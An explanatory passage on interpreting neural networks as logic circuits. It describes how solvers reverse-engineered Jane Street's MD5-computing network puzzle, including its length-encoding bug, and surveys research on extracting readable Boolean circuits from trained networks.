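The match was based on tests rather than a proof, and the network turned out to compute MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex matched neurons to the variables of an ordinary MD5 program by comparing their values, then followed a long text through the blocks until the network and the program disagreed. The fault was in the first seven layers, which store the text's length in bits as four bytes. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 + 1 × 256, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street told him that the bug was unintentional.

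Alex found the answer by trying pairs of words from a large word list, not through the bug. The puzzle's creator had chosen two lowercase English words as the secret text, and a list of 10,000 common words had already failed. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later solver's account, gives the words as "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. This solver read the target value from the constants and ignored all but the last two of the network's 2,721 layers, which works only for someone who knows that the other layers compute MD5.

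Jane Street later set a similar puzzle in hardware, *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC*. Solvers receive a chip's unlabelled layout and must work out the netlist and the circuit's purpose. Jane Street also tells them that the physical arrangement gives clues to the function.

### Exact gates and familiar functions

Knowing a network's exact gates is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding it. The small MNIST network from 2022 has 48,000 gates, far fewer than in the largest chip that Subramanyan and colleagues analysed, and each gate computes a known function. But the gates alone don't explain how the network recognizes a 7. The puzzle network started with about 2 million nodes, none of them labelled as gates, yet one student identified its algorithm.

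The network's design helped Alex because its creator repeated one block, used few kinds of node and chose a published function. The published function probably helped most. If the network had used a private hash function, he would have seen the same 32 blocks but had no known function to match them to.

Training alone may produce a readable network if the task has a compact solution. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) trained a network of threshold units, which are similar to binarized neurons, to multiply. The network started with more units than it needed, and training had to find both the wiring and the logical operations. It produced a readable circuit of nine units. A SAT-based search using comparable gates found that the smallest possible circuit has eight.

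*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks on random Boolean formulas that join pairs of inputs with AND and combine the results with OR. Paired inputs had similar patterns of weights in the first layer, and these similarities were enough to reconstruct the whole formula if the network had seen enough examples to generalize fairly well. The method resembles the shared-neighbours cue for grouping flip-flops. But the researchers knew what kind of formula to look for, which they would not know for an image classifier.

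Even a simple function can have many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small network trained to compute XOR and found 59 network circuits and 114,230 ways to interpret them as logic. One interpretation is "A or B, but not both", while others are longer formulas with the same truth table. An equivalence check would accept all these formulas, so it can't identify which one best describes how the network works.

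*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by building each logical operation from a known group of neurons. A reader then doesn't have to search for the gates, but would still have to work out what a long sequence of them is for.

A more direct experiment would be to train a logic-gate network with learned wiring to add two 4-bit numbers, then run the word and component tools on it. If they recovered an adder, that would show that they can work on a circuit no human designed. If they failed on a network that added perfectly, the likely reason would be that they rely on the regular patterns of human designs, since the network's gates would be as exact as a chip's.
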